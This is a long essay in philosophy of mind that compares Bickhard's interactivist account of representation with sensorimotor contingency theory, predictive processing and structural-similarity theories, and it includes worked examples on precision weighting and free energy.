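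Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past cases do not show which of the two a person had in mind. Saul Kripke imagined an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers that large, their past answers do not show that they meant addition. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu replies that these puzzles depend on someone deliberately adding a condition to a class that was already implicitly defined. Goodman's answer to this kind of reply was that if a language had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as its basic colour words, its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green".

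The interactivist has a stronger reply to Goodman, which appeals to how the system works rather than to the words that describe it. No step in the three-feature procedure is sensitive to the date. The system would therefore end in A in 110 after any date, so A cannot define a class whose members change on a given date. This settles which class the system has defined, even though all its past interactions fit both classes. The lever might still stop working after that date, but a theory of content does not have to rule that out.

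Kripke's puzzle is harder because what a person would do includes the mistakes they would make. People who mean addition still get long sums wrong. Similarly, cold weather might make the probe for feature 2 read "on" when the feature is off. The system would then end in A in environment 100 on a cold day, so by the definition that environment belongs to A's class. Most people would rather say the probe had malfunctioned, but that judgement needs a standard for how the probe ought to work, and implicit definition refers only to what the system would do.

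Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu recognises that appealing to what the system would do is not enough. She suggests that the system's history, its ability to detect its own errors and the procedures it actually follows may supply what is missing, but she does not work out how. The appeal to history fits badly with Bickhard's theory, since he criticises Millikan for letting the past determine content. Detecting errors does not solve the problem either. If the lever fails on a cold day, the system can register the failure, but this does not show whether the probe misread feature 2 or whether A was always an unreliable sign that the lever would work. Bickhard bases his own standard for malfunction on the conditions a living system needs to keep itself going, and these are not part of implicit definition.

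## Perception as mastery of sensorimotor contingencies

Sensorimotor contingency theory is so close to interactivism that Bickhard borrows some of its examples. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, guided by practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules for how sensory input would change with movement.

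The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë wanted to explain why seeing feels the way it does. Many scientists assume that the brain produces the experience of seeing by building an internal representation of the scene. O'Regan and Noë object that this does not explain why activity in such a representation should produce any experience at all, or why seeing feels different from hearing, since signals from both senses reach the brain as nerve impulses. They think the difference lies in the rules by which sensory input changes with movement. Closing the eyes blocks visual input but does not affect sound. Walking forwards makes the image on the retina expand, while moving towards a sound makes it louder but hardly changes its pitch.

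### A plate seen at an angle

Other contingencies depend on the object. If someone looks across a table at a round plate, and their line of sight meets the table top at 30 degrees, the plate's image is an ellipse half as high as it is wide. An oval card of those proportions, propped up to face the viewer squarely, would give an image of the same shape. The two images would differ in shape if the viewer stood up and leaned over the table. The figures below give the height of each image divided by its width, ignoring small effects of perspective.

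| Angle of the line of sight to the table top | Round plate | Propped oval card |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 90° (directly above) | 1.00 | 0.25 |

On the sensorimotor account, a person who sees a plate as round is prepared for its image to become rounder as they lean over it. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all distortions that movement could produce in it. That set is infinite, but they hold that the brain can extract the laws behind it. They mention a patient, born blind, who gained sight through surgery and was surprised by how much a coin's apparent shape changed when it turned.

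A contingency can also identify a shape regardless of how the brain codes it. If the eye moves along a long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors. This would be true even if someone scrambled the optic nerve, because it follows from the straightness of the line.

Knowledge of these laws is practical. Nobody could describe every way a plate's image might change, but people notice unusual changes when they put on new glasses or look into a fish tank. O'Regan and Noë add that being aware of something involves using this knowledge in thought and planning. A driver who is deep in conversation may respond to the car ahead without being aware that it is red. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) makes the stronger claim that sensorimotor knowledge is part of perceiving, not just a help to it.

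### Touch arrays driven by a camera

In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a device that gives blind people information from a camera through their skin. In one version, 400 vibrators on the user's back reproduced the pattern of light and dark in the camera's image. O'Regan and Noë report that users generally failed to identify objects while the camera was fixed. When they could move it themselves, they succeeded and began to locate the objects in the space around them instead of on their skin. Trained users could switch from feeling the image on their back to feeling it on their forehead without difficulty. When someone moved the zoom control and the image suddenly grew, one user threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrators were on his back.

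The contrast between fixed and movable cameras may be less sharp than this suggests. The review *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* describes volunteers who sat in a dental chair and attended to the sensations on their backs while objects passed in front of a camera on a tripod. Over days of training, they learned to tell horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines apart, and the more advanced users could distinguish simple objects and faces. The technique worked better when users could point the camera, but by the review's account, they had already learned a good deal without doing so.

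O'Regan and Noë could reply that the volunteers had learned to read patterns on their skin, and that users perceive objects at a distance only if they control the camera. This claim is narrower, but other work fits it. *The co-constitution of the self and the world* reports that people who use the device actively can perceive the position and form of distant objects. Charles Lenay attached to people's fingers a single light sensor that beeped or vibrated whenever it pointed at a light. Users came to sense an object in front of them even when they were receiving no signal, which suggests that the signals they could obtain mattered as well as those they were getting.

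In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz (2006) doubts that the experience is visual. He points out that a cane also provides information about objects beyond the body, yet its user feels them by touch. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell would not start to smell smoke after learning what a smoke alarm means. Prinz suspects that users of the device make automatic inferences from touch. O'Regan and Noë answer that seeing comes in degrees. The device preserves the rules for position and size but lacks colour and depth from two eyes, so they think its users do see to some extent.

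### Distorting goggles

In experiments that Ivo Kohler published in 1951, people wore prisms that changed how the image on the retina moved when they turned their heads. One wearer saw walls slant, a truck bend and the road arch like a wave. Noë calls this experiential blindness. The light reaching the wearer's eyes was sharp and full of information, but the wearer no longer knew how it would change with movement.

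Noë describes how people adapt to goggles that reverse left and right. At first, objects on the left look as if they are on the right, and later they also sound and feel as if they are on the right. If the wearers actively explore their surroundings, the objects eventually look as if they are on the left again. Taking the goggles off then disrupts vision much as putting them on did.

O'Regan and Noë emphasize that adaptation is uneven. After 18 days, one of Kohler's subjects saw traffic on the correct side of the road but still saw number plates in mirror writing. In a similar study by James Taylor, adaptation was specific to the activities and body parts the wearer had trained. We would expect this unevenness if seeing involves many separate skills, but it is hard to explain if the brain learns to turn a single picture round.

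Prinz denies that the wearers are blind in any sense, since they see a normal but reversed scene when they stand still. He thinks adaptation changes their movements and leaves the reversed picture as it was, just as people learn to comb their hair in a mirror without the reflection changing place. He cites brain studies that found the crucial changes in areas associated with the body, not in the visual cortex. Even if adaptation did change how things look, the link between movement and vision might only be causal. Watching a speaker's lips can change which speech sound people hear, but nobody concludes that seeing is part of hearing.

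This last objection is the strongest, because none of these experiments distinguishes a cause of perception from a part of it. But Prinz also gives anticipation a role. He thinks the distortions occur because the goggles make people's mental images of what will happen next inaccurate.

O'Regan and Noë say that nobody can test a general framework directly, so they do not intend their evidence as a test, but they do offer one prediction. Suppose a computer tracks someone's gaze and shows a patch as red whenever they look straight at it and green whenever they look away. After training, red at the centre of vision and green at the edge should look like the same colour. Nobody had done exactly this experiment when O'Regan and Noë wrote.

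### What the perceiver anticipates

Bickhard agrees with the sensorimotor account that seeing a line as straight means anticipating an unchanged pattern of stimulation as the eye scans along it. He also adopts its treatment of red. Colour receptors are unevenly distributed across the retina, so each shift of gaze changes the pattern that a red spot produces. These changes form a mathematical group, in which keeping still changes nothing, any two shifts have the same effect as some single shift, and every shift can be undone. On his account, someone who sees a spot as red anticipates the group of changes that red produces, even if they only glance at it.

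An interactivist can therefore treat a contingency as a special kind of indication, in which the interaction *i* is a movement and the outcomes in *O* are patterns of sensory input. But interactivism also allows other kinds of outcomes, such as no longer being hungry. Suppose someone walks round a wax apple, intending to eat it. Its image changes just as a real apple's would, so they know how to explore its shape and colour by sight, but their anticipation of a meal is false. A sensorimotor theorist could add the contingencies of biting and tasting, but these go beyond what makes the experience visual.

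Sensorimotor theorists also have to explain whether movement changes sensory stimulation or how things appear. A review that shares the title of Noë's book, *Action in Perception*, observes that he often speaks of the two interchangeably. A tilted plate's image on the retina is elliptical whether or not the viewer notices. But Noë also accepts that there is a sense in which a tilted coin looks elliptical, which is a claim about experience. If contingencies connect movements with appearances, they presuppose some of the experience they were supposed to explain.

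Prinz also objects that a rule that sensation S will follow movement M makes sense only if one can identify S independently of the movement. Interactivists can identify outcomes by their effects in the system, without giving them any content of their own. O'Regan and Noë could respond similarly by referring only to stimulation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has since recast contingencies as part of the brain's predictive models.

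### Experience and truth

O'Regan and Noë mainly want to explain the character of experience, whereas Bickhard mainly wants to explain how something in an animal can be true or false. He holds that experience is inherently anticipative, but his account of truth does not depend on any view about how red looks or why seeing feels different from touching.

This makes interactivism less vulnerable to Prinz's objections. Even if users of the touch array feel only vibrations, they have learned to anticipate where an object is and what would happen if they reached for it, and those anticipations can be wrong. Bickhard can also accept that people learn something with a fixed camera, because in his account a system can differentiate its surroundings without acting on them.

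He could even accept Prinz's account of the goggles. Suppose the picture stays reversed, and the wearer simply learns to reach left when an object appears on the right. The same visual state now sets up an indication of a different reach, so its content has changed even though the picture looks the same. Because interactivism is this flexible, the experiments give little support to it in particular. They are evidence that people learn what to expect from their movements, which most rival theories also accept.

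### Affordances and representation

Gibson's affordances are possibilities for action. A chair affords sitting to an adult, for example, and a fly affords eating to a frog. O'Regan and Noë consider the idea strongly related to their own. Bickhard says his anticipations are similar to affordances but extends them to every scale of interaction, including small eye movements. In *Interactivism*, he says that perceiving is much closer to Gibson's model than to the passive encoding of sensory input.

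They differ on representation. An affordance is a fact about an animal and its environment, so it cannot be false, but the animal's readiness to act on it can be, because the affordance may not exist. In the notation for truth conditions, E(*i*, *O*) is the set of environments that afford *i* with an outcome in *O*. Affordances therefore make indications true, but Bickhard's account needs the indications as well.

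O'Regan and Noë argue that seeing does not require a copy of the scene in the brain, because people can use the world as an outside memory and consult it by moving their eyes or attention. In experiments on change blindness, people often miss large changes to a picture if a brief flicker accompanies them. In a flight simulator, two of eight experienced pilots landed straight through a clearly visible aircraft on the runway. These results make it doubtful that people are aware of everything in front of them, although the brain might still store details that it fails to compare.

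Bickhard does not believe in an inner copy either, so the dispute here is partly about the word "representation". In his *Précis*, Noë accepts that the brain very likely contains internal states with content, and denies only that perceiving is the process of building them. In later work, he calls his position actionism and again denies that perception builds representations, but insists that it requires understanding.

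A sensorimotor theorist might go further and argue that perception needs no states that are true or false. Someone following a ball with their eyes adjusts to its movement, and if one adjustment goes wrong, they make another. Their skill can fail without any state being false, as when a cyclist wobbles. Because they can keep looking at the ball, they don't need an internal state that is true of it.

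This reply works well for continuous tracking but less well for a glance. Someone who takes the propped oval card for a round plate is mistaken before moving, when no adjustment has failed yet. O'Regan and Noë compare perceivers to a missile guidance system that stores a program for each type of aircraft and calls up the one it needs. A system that called up the wrong program would already be unprepared for what its target would do. Bickhard would call this a false indication. A theorist who avoids the word "false" still has to distinguish the right program from the wrong one before anything goes wrong. Noë himself uses such language when he says that people who have partly adapted to the goggles have experiences with "nonveridical content".

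### What it means to know a contingency

O'Regan and Noë also use the missile to explain mastery. When the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts right, and the guidance system has mastery if it handles such changes well enough to follow the target. A simple controller might do this by always turning towards the side the image has drifted to. This controller would have no state specific to where the image would go if the missile turned, so it would fail the first of the three functional conditions for anticipation. Mastery in this sense therefore requires less than Bickhard's anticipation.

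Their account of human perceivers seems to require more. They quote Gilbert Ryle's description of a man looking at a thimble, who is "ready to anticipate, though he need not actually anticipate" how it would look from elsewhere. This might mean that he has a specific state for each new view, or only that no normal view would surprise him. *Knowing What?* argues that theories of this kind must make sense of practical knowledge without appealing to representation, and it criticises the sensorimotor approach as too conservative in this respect. Bickhard does not face this demand, because he regards readiness for particular outcomes as already representational.

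Both theories distinguish the knowledge a person is using from the other knowledge they have. O'Regan and Noë say that people have mastered the contingencies of many objects but perceive only those whose contingencies they are currently exercising. Bickhard similarly distinguishes the conditional readiness to set up indications from the indications that are currently active.

The standard for mastery is less clear. O'Regan and Noë say that it depends on the system's purpose and usual setting. For example, a guidance system installed in a funfair ride might need to lurch in ways that would be faults in a missile. They add that even a broken guidance system has an ineffectual kind of mastery. A missile's users decide what it is for, but nobody decides this for a frog, which is why Bickhard ties the standard to survival.

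## Predictive processing and what the brain predicts

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatches to correct its estimates of what is causing that input. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference. Its most influential current version comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Predictive processing gives anticipation as large a role as interactivism does, and it proposes a brain mechanism for the knowledge that O'Regan and Noë called mastery. But Bickhard regards it as a sophisticated version of the view that all representation is encoding.

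### Prediction error and precision

A generative model predicts sensory signals from an estimate of their causes. The prediction error is the difference between the actual signal and the predicted one. How much an error changes the estimate depends on precision, a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance.

Suppose the man in the kitchen reaches into the fridge in poor light. He expects the milk carton to be 10 centimetres from the edge of the shelf, and this expectation has a precision of 1. A glimpse puts the carton at 14 centimetres, with a precision of 3. The new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

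(1 × 10 + 3 × 14) / (1 + 3) = 13

The prediction error is 4, and the glimpse has three quarters of the total precision, so the estimate moves by 3. If worse light reduced the glimpse's precision to 1/3, a quarter of the new total, the estimate would move by only 1, to 11.

The brain would need many such steps at once. On the usual account, it has a hierarchy of levels, and each level predicts the activity of the one below and receives back only what it failed to predict. Higher levels deal with more abstract or slower-changing features of the surroundings. Many theorists identify attention with the adjustment of precision, so that attending to a signal gives its errors more weight.

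The brain usually responds less to a stimulus it has just received. Egner and colleagues found that this reduction disappeared when people did not expect the repetition. This is some evidence for predictive processing, since tired neurons alone are a hard way to explain it. Seth (2014), in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, cites this result but accepts that unequivocal neural evidence was still lacking. In a more recent review, Sophian writes that the theory's explanatory power still depends on closer ties to neuroscience and rigorous testing.

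A system that only updates estimates in this way meets one of the three functional conditions for anticipation, because a mismatch changes its later processing. But it predicts what will come next without regard to what it might do, so it has no state specific to the outcome of an action and can't use such a state to choose an action.

### Active inference

The man could also remove the mismatch by pushing the carton back to 10 centimetres. Friston's theory of active inference covers both changing the prediction to fit the signal and acting to change the signal. The theory also uses prediction to explain how the arm moves. The brain predicts how the arm will feel in its new position, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true.

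The two strategies achieve different things. Friston's name for the quantity that the system reduces is free energy. In this example, leaving out constants, it is:

F = ½ [1 × (estimate − 10)² + 3 × (signal − estimate)²]

The man's initial estimate is 10 and the signal is 14, so F is 24. Changing the estimate to 13 lowers F to 6, the lowest value possible for this signal. The remaining 6 is the surprisal, a measure of how improbable the signal is under the model. If he pushes the carton to 10 centimetres, F falls to 0. His initial belief that the carton was at 10 centimetres then functions as a goal.

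More elaborate versions compare policies, or possible courses of action. The system predicts what it would sense under each policy and favours those whose predicted outcomes are close to the ones it prefers, or which would reduce its uncertainty. Seth adapts an example from Friston and colleagues in which someone sitting in a garden notices a fluttering at the edge of their vision. The person's model suggests a bird and predicts how much uncertainty would remain after various eye movements, and the person looks where it would fall most.

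Active inference is closest to interactivism here. A policy corresponds to an interaction *i*, and the predictions under that policy correspond to the indicated outcomes *O*. The system has a separate prediction for each option, uses those predictions to choose, and changes when they fail, so it meets all three conditions.

Predictive processing still differs from Bickhard's account over truth. An indication in Bickhard's sense is false if the interaction would end outside *O*, but a probability distribution usually gives every outcome some chance. After the glimpse, the man's estimate of 13 has a precision of 4, and so a standard deviation of half a centimetre. Finding the carton at 14 would be unlikely but would not contradict his prediction. To call the estimate false, a theorist must add a threshold for how accurate it has to be. The reach can provide one, since his hand either closes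 on the carton or misses it.

### Counterfactual predictions and the sense that things are real

Noë asked why people looking at a tomato seem aware of its back, which they cannot see. Seth treats this as part of perceptual presence, the sense that what one perceives is really there in the world. He proposes that the brain's model predicts how sensory input would change under many possible movements, including ones the person never makes. The richer these predictions, the more strongly the person experiences the object as present.

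Seth uses René Magritte's painting of a pipe as an example. Viewers cannot bring the back of the painted pipe into view by moving, so the model of a picture supports fewer predictions than the model of a pipe. The same reasoning applies to synaesthesia, in which a letter or a sound regularly produces an extra experience, such as a colour. According to the 2026 study *Exploring the link between synesthesia and lucid dreaming through perceptual presence*, about 1% of people see colours with letters. These colours can be vivid, but synaesthetes do not take them to be part of the world. On Seth's account, this is because the colours do not vary with movement in any rich pattern, so the brain has little to learn about how they would change.

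Synaesthesia was already a problem for sensorimotor theory. Some people see green when they hear the word "red", though nothing they could do with the word would follow the rules for seeing green things. Seth can say that the brain's model still predicts a colour but lacks the further predictions that would make the colour seem real.

O'Regan and Noë left open whether someone who knows how a thimble would look from elsewhere has a specific state for each view. Seth answers that the model encodes predictions of these views explicitly. He contrasts this with standard predictive coding, which ignores the effects of action, and with basic active inference, which leaves such predictions implicit. He adds that people can have these predictions without acting on them, just as Bickhard's frog has indications for flies it ignores.

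Seth's proposal soon drew objections. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, distinguishes mastery as a set of states inside the agent from mastery that also involves the world, and urges Seth to shift his emphasis from the brain to the world. Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, question the mathematics, which Seth had deliberately put aside. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* (2019) separates seeing something as solid from experiencing it as present. The distinction is useful because predictions about the back of a tomato explain seeing it as solid more directly than experiencing it as present.

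Seth's account still resembles interactivism despite these objections, but it explains something different. Seth can explain why a wax apple seems as real as an edible one, while an interactivist wants to know which of the viewer's anticipations are false. A review of Seth's later book, *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth* (2026), criticizes him for taking a rather passive view of perceiving. This criticism applies more to basic predictive coding than to the 2014 article, where the predictions are about the effects of movement.

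### Predicting input and anticipating interaction

Bickhard's most basic objection is that predictive models still treat sensory input as encodings. Inference needs premises, so if perception is inference, the input must already represent something before the brain can infer anything from it. He says nobody in several thousand years has explained how a physical effect on the senses could become a representation.

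However, calculating the error does not require this assumption. To compute an error of 4, the system only has to compare an incoming signal with one it has produced, and neither signal has to be about anything. A prediction error is therefore the same kind of internal check that Bickhard (2015) uses to answer the sceptic in *Toward a Model of Functional Brain Processes I*.

The objection has more force against the estimates. The number 13 is supposed to be about the carton, but comparing two signals does not give it that content. Some defenders answer that the model represents the world because its structure resembles the world's, which Bickhard would regard as another correspondence. Here the two sides disagree about what content is, so changing the terminology would not settle the dispute.

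Predictive processing and interactivism also differ on what the brain anticipates. In predictive processing, it anticipates sensory input. On Bickhard's account, each small region of the brain continually prepares for its own next activity, a process he calls microgenesis. He accepts that the two descriptions coincide if a region only registers input. For instance, according to both theories, when an animal stops reacting to a repeated tone, its brain has come to expect the tone.

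Much of this difference disappears if "input" includes signals from muscles and internal organs, and signals between parts of the brain. The two sides still disagree about how the brain works. Bickhard says that a hierarchy of predictions and errors partly fits the visual system but not the brain as a whole. His counterexamples include loops from the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back, the widespread release of dopamine, and the activity of astrocytes, which are brain cells that are not neurons. Defenders of the hierarchy can suggest that dopamine helps to set precision, but they still need to explain the other cases. Neuroscientists can investigate these questions without first agreeing on a theory of representation. If the hierarchy turned out to be wrong, the brain might still make predictions by some other means.

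### When a difference is an error

Bickhard thinks predictive systems settle into states in which the difference between two signals is small, much as a marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point without correcting a mistake about its height. In his view, calling the difference an "error" suggests a standard that the theory has not provided.

In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, the philosopher Andy Clark describes the conservative view as treating a prediction error as information that the brain's current hypothesis does not yet explain, whereas his radical view treats it as information that the organism has not yet used to guide its dealings with the world. He notes that the mathematics is the same either way and calls the change partly cosmetic. The change brings predictive processing closer to Bickhard's interest in action, but it does not answer him, because failing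 to use information is only a fault if the organism needed to use it.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) give a better answer in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*. They treat free energy as a measure of how poorly an animal's internal processes fit its surroundings, and they judge that fit by what the animal needs to stay alive. If a person's body had a temperature of 39.8°C and simply came to expect it, the prediction error would vanish, but the person would not survive for long. They would have to act, perhaps by going to the doctor, because changing the prediction cannot reduce surprisal. In the same way, the man's new estimate left 6 units of free energy that only moving the carton could remove.

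Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that if the brain is a scientist, it is a crooked one, because it is committed in advance to the theory that it is alive and arranges its experiments to confirm it.

The fever example shows that an organism can have zero prediction error and still be making a fatal mistake, so Bickhard is right that subtraction alone does not provide a norm. But Bruineberg and colleagues do not rely on subtraction alone. Like Bickhard, they look for the norm in an organism's continued existence.

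Friston explains the tendency to minimise surprise by natural selection: organisms that lacked it died out. Bickhard also objects that this makes the tendency a result of evolutionary history, whereas living things have to maintain themselves because of what they are. The objection works against Friston's explanation but not against everyone who uses the mathematics. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, report the principle as the claim that biological systems are defined by resisting the drift into disorder that would kill them. If that is the claim, the two sides largely agree about where the norm comes from.

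### Pain and hot peppers

Bickhard illustrates the problem with a rat that hears a tone signaling an electric shock from the floor of its cage. If all that matters is predicting input, the rat could correctly predict the pain and stay where it is. A related puzzle is why people don't look for a dark room and stay there, since input is easy to predict when there is hardly any.

Friston's reply is that animals have built-in expectations at the highest level of the hierarchy, such as an expectation of not being in pain. A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the rat's model gives shock a prior probability of 0.01 and no shock 0.99, as a statement of what it prefers. If it stays, it predicts a shock with probability 0.9. If it moves, it predicts one with probability 0.1. A standard measure of how far a prediction *q* diverges from a preference *p* is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over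 the outcomes:

- Staying: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82
- Moving: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.14

The rat moves, even though its prediction about staying was accurate.

Friston has argued that the theory doesn't need separate notions of goals or value. Bickhard thinks it only hides them in the priors, and the calculation supports him. The negative logarithm of each preference acts as a penalty, about 4.6 for a shock and 0.01 for no shock. The rat is equally uncertain under both policies, so their scores differ only because of these penalties. The substantive questions are where the 4.6 comes from and how experience could change it, not whether to call it a penalty or an improbable expectation.

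People sometimes want darkness, to sleep or hide, and some learn to enjoy the burn of hot peppers. Bickhard expects defenders of predictive processing to keep adding special expectations to cover such exceptions until the list becomes absurd.

Bruineberg and colleagues can handle some of the exceptions without a list, because on their account what counts as surprising depends on the animal's current state. Apples attract hungry people and blankets attract cold ones, and a tired person might similarly come to expect darkness. The account can also handle play and exploration without much difficulty, since a policy can score well by reducing uncertainty. A taste for peppers is harder to explain, because a person may dislike them at 15 and love them at 25 when equally hungry, so the preference itself must have changed.

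In Bickhard's own account, the brain cannot subtract pain as it can a repeated tone. Pain keeps disrupting the processes that failed to anticipate it, so the rat can restore them only by escaping. He suggests that people find ways to interact with peppers that they can anticipate and that do not cause fear or anxiety.

Clark gives a similar answer to a reader who asked why a hungry person doesn't just predict that their stomach will stay empty. He says that particular errors need particular remedies, so only a change in the relevant state of the body or the world will correct them. Both men therefore hold that an organism cannot cancel certain signals just by predicting them. Bickhard's objection works against the claim that prediction can replace cost, but an active inference theorist who accepts costs can agree with most of what he says about the rat. Neither side has explained in any detail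 how people learn to like peppers.

### Built-in priors and learning

In a hierarchy, the estimate at one level becomes the prior for the level below. The top level has nothing above it, so Bickhard concludes that its priors must be innate. He adds that the quantities the model assigns probabilities to must also be there in advance. The man can revise his estimate of the carton's position only because his model already includes position. Learning would then adjust numbers within a fixed framework and never produce a new kind of representation.

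As Seth explains, a hierarchy can learn most of its priors from the stream of data, so evolution need not have supplied them all. This partly answers the first point, but it concerns the values of the quantities and does not explain how there can be new quantities at all, which is the second point.

Bickhard thinks learning works by variation and selection: a system tries out new ways of interacting and keeps those that succeed. This also needs a starting point, since something must generate the variations and something must count as success. Bayesian arithmetic doesn't prevent a predictive system from including a process that proposes new variables and discards the useless ones. Clark says that a good model guides action successfully and has few parameters, which is one possible test for new variables. The limitation Bickhard identifies therefore applies to models with a fixed set of variables,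 but it is no reason to think that a predictive system could never learn new ones.

### Hypotheses, frugal models and grip

Interactivism is further from some predictive theories than from others. Gallagher and Allen distinguish three. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain is cut off from the world and infers what lies outside, and he places the boundary at the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. Clark also thinks the brain has a model, but often one that uses few resources and suits whatever the organism is doing. Gallagher and Allen prefer a third view, predictive engagement, on which the brain is one part of a loop that runs through the body and the environment. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020), in *A tale of two densities*, likewise complain that people have confused active inference with theories centred on the brain. Bickhard's charge of encodingism is most convincing against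 Hohwy.

Clark's example of a strategy that takes little computation comes close to interactivism. A gannet diving for fish has to fold its wings just before it hits the water. It can time this by how fast the image of the surface expands. At a constant speed, a small patch that spans 2 degrees and is growing by 4 degrees a second is half a second from impact, so the gannet doesn't need to estimate its height or speed. Bickhard would say that the expanding image differentiates the situation and sets up an indication that folding the wings will now work.

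Clark still thinks such predictions have content, though it is very unlike the content of a sentence. He argues that without content, the asymmetry between predictions and errors would be mysterious, because an error results from comparing one thing with another. Bruineberg and colleagues place less weight on representation. They think the model's function is to help the animal improve its grip on the situation, rather than to represent the environment as such.

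Suppose a gannet dives at a wet car park that looks like the sea. If the poor fit between the bird and its surroundings already exists during the dive, then "poor fit" means the same as Bickhard's "false", and the dispute is about words. But Bruineberg and colleagues also say that free energy depends on the animal's sensory states and internal dynamics, and is low when the animal anticipates what it senses. During the dive, the gannet senses just what it would sense over water, so its free energy stays low until it hits the ground. In Bickhard's theory, the bird is wrong as soon as it anticipates a safe entry into the water.

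## Whether success in action is enough for truth

On Bickhard's account, the gannet is wrong about the car park because its dive would not end as the bird anticipates. A defender of correspondence can agree that the gannet is wrong but still think the account leaves out why most dives over the sea succeed. If they succeed because a structure inside the bird matches the world, then the match may be what gives the structure its content, and success may be only a result of it.

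### Guides, trails and maps

Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, compares three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local who knows the way, another follows a trail of little red balls that happens to lead to the right place, and the third uses a map. Something guides all three, but Gładziejewski thinks only the map is a representation, because its user relies on a structural similarity between the map and the streets. Two things are structurally similar if relations among the parts of one match relations among the parts of the other. The London Underground map, for example, distorts distances but preserves the order of the stations on each line.

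On what he calls a two-factor theory, a representation has to guide action, and its success has to depend causally on structural similarity. If someone redrew the map to match the streets less well, its user would get lost more often. This test does not quite separate the map from the trail of balls, since moving a few balls would also send their follower the wrong way. But the balls have to lie along the route to work, whereas a map in someone's pocket can be right or wrong about streets on the far side of the city.

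The theory needs structures that can work without a reader, because nobody reads maps inside the brain. Gładziejewski takes his example from Rick Grush, who proposed that the motor system runs an internal model of the muscles and skeleton. The model anticipates the results of motor commands, and the brain compares these anticipations with feedback from the senses. The anticipations are accurate to the extent that the model works the way the body does.

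Some defenders of predictive processing similarly argue that an animal can regulate its body only if the structure of its brain's generative model resembles the causal structure of its surroundings closely enough. They add that this same structure both drives the brain's computations and determines what the model represents. If so, the content belongs to the system's own workings, which Bickhard demands and thinks historical theories cannot provide.

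Rats may have maps of this kind. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, describes research on place cells, hippocampal nerve cells that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a difficult point in a maze, cells for places further along also fire. These "sweeps" cover places less than a metre ahead, where the rat will usually arrive within a few seconds, and they do not occur while it runs in a wheel. Another part of the brain, the ventral striatum, appears to evaluate the possible routes and signal when a reward differs from what the rat expected. Miłkowski acknowledges that researchers still knew little about how these expectations become linked to particular actions.

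Miłkowski accepts that rats have maps, but he thinks a rat's place cells have content because they help to control what the rat does and because its brain evaluates the results. On his view, similarity explains only the format of the states that carry the content. If the cells fire as they normally do in one maze, the rat will behave as if it were in that maze, even if someone has put it in another maze of the same shape. The map fits both mazes equally well, so a poor fit cannot be what makes the rat mistaken. Because he also shares Bickhard's emphasis on system-detectable error, Miłkowski is at least as close to Bickhard as to Gładziejewski.

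### Whether content does any work

Gładziejewski also argues that interactivism makes content redundant. He borrows a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who says that anyone calling an internal state a representation must show that it does the job of one. A gun's firing pin has the function of moving when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Gładziejewski says the same of the nerve cells that respond to small, dark, moving things and set off a frog's tongue. If an indication has content only in the sense that the indicated action has conditions of success, then the action and its conditions explain everything the frog does, and content adds nothing to the explanation.

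Gładziejewski's counterexample is a simulated agent that Randall Beer produced by artificial evolution. Objects fall towards the agent, which moves sideways to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Patterns of activity for the two responses seem to compete in its neural network until the agent commits to one. Beer found nothing in the network that worked like a representation of either shape, yet Gładziejewski thinks Bickhard's theory would have to count the competing patterns as indications.

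This is doubtful, because the agent, as Gładziejewski describes it, has states that lead towards catching or avoiding but no state specific to how a catch would turn out. The agent therefore fails the first of the three functional conditions for anticipation. Gładziejewski notes that Bickhard sometimes requires an indication of outcomes as well as actions, but the counterexample does not address this requirement. The counterexample works better against the broader version of the theory, in which even a bacterium's swimming counts as a minimal form of representing.

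An interactivist might reply that the ability to detect errors makes a state a representation. Gładziejewski answers with two imaginary robots whose networks contain no representations. One robot uses signals of failure to correct its movement immediately, and the other uses them to adjust its network for next time. He sees no reason why either ability should give a robot representations.

He is right that registering a failure is not enough. But a system would be doing more than either robot needs to if it specified an outcome in advance, used that outcome to choose an action, and then compared the result with it. The specification would also help explain the system's behaviour. Two systems could make the same movement with the same result, and only the one that had anticipated a different result would register a failure.

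### The grooved card

Bickhard illustrates his objections to structural similarity with an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who holds that a structure represents whatever has the same structure. A toy car has a slot for a card with a groove in it. As the card moves into the car, a peg follows the groove from side to side and turns the front wheels. If the bends in the groove match the turns of a maze, the car gets through the maze, and the groove seems to represent the maze.

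Bickhard objects that the card has no structure apart from a way of reading it. Suppose the groove bends left, right, right, but a suitable sensor would translate the varying magnetisation along it as right, left, right. A car with that sensor instead of a peg would take a different path when given the same card.

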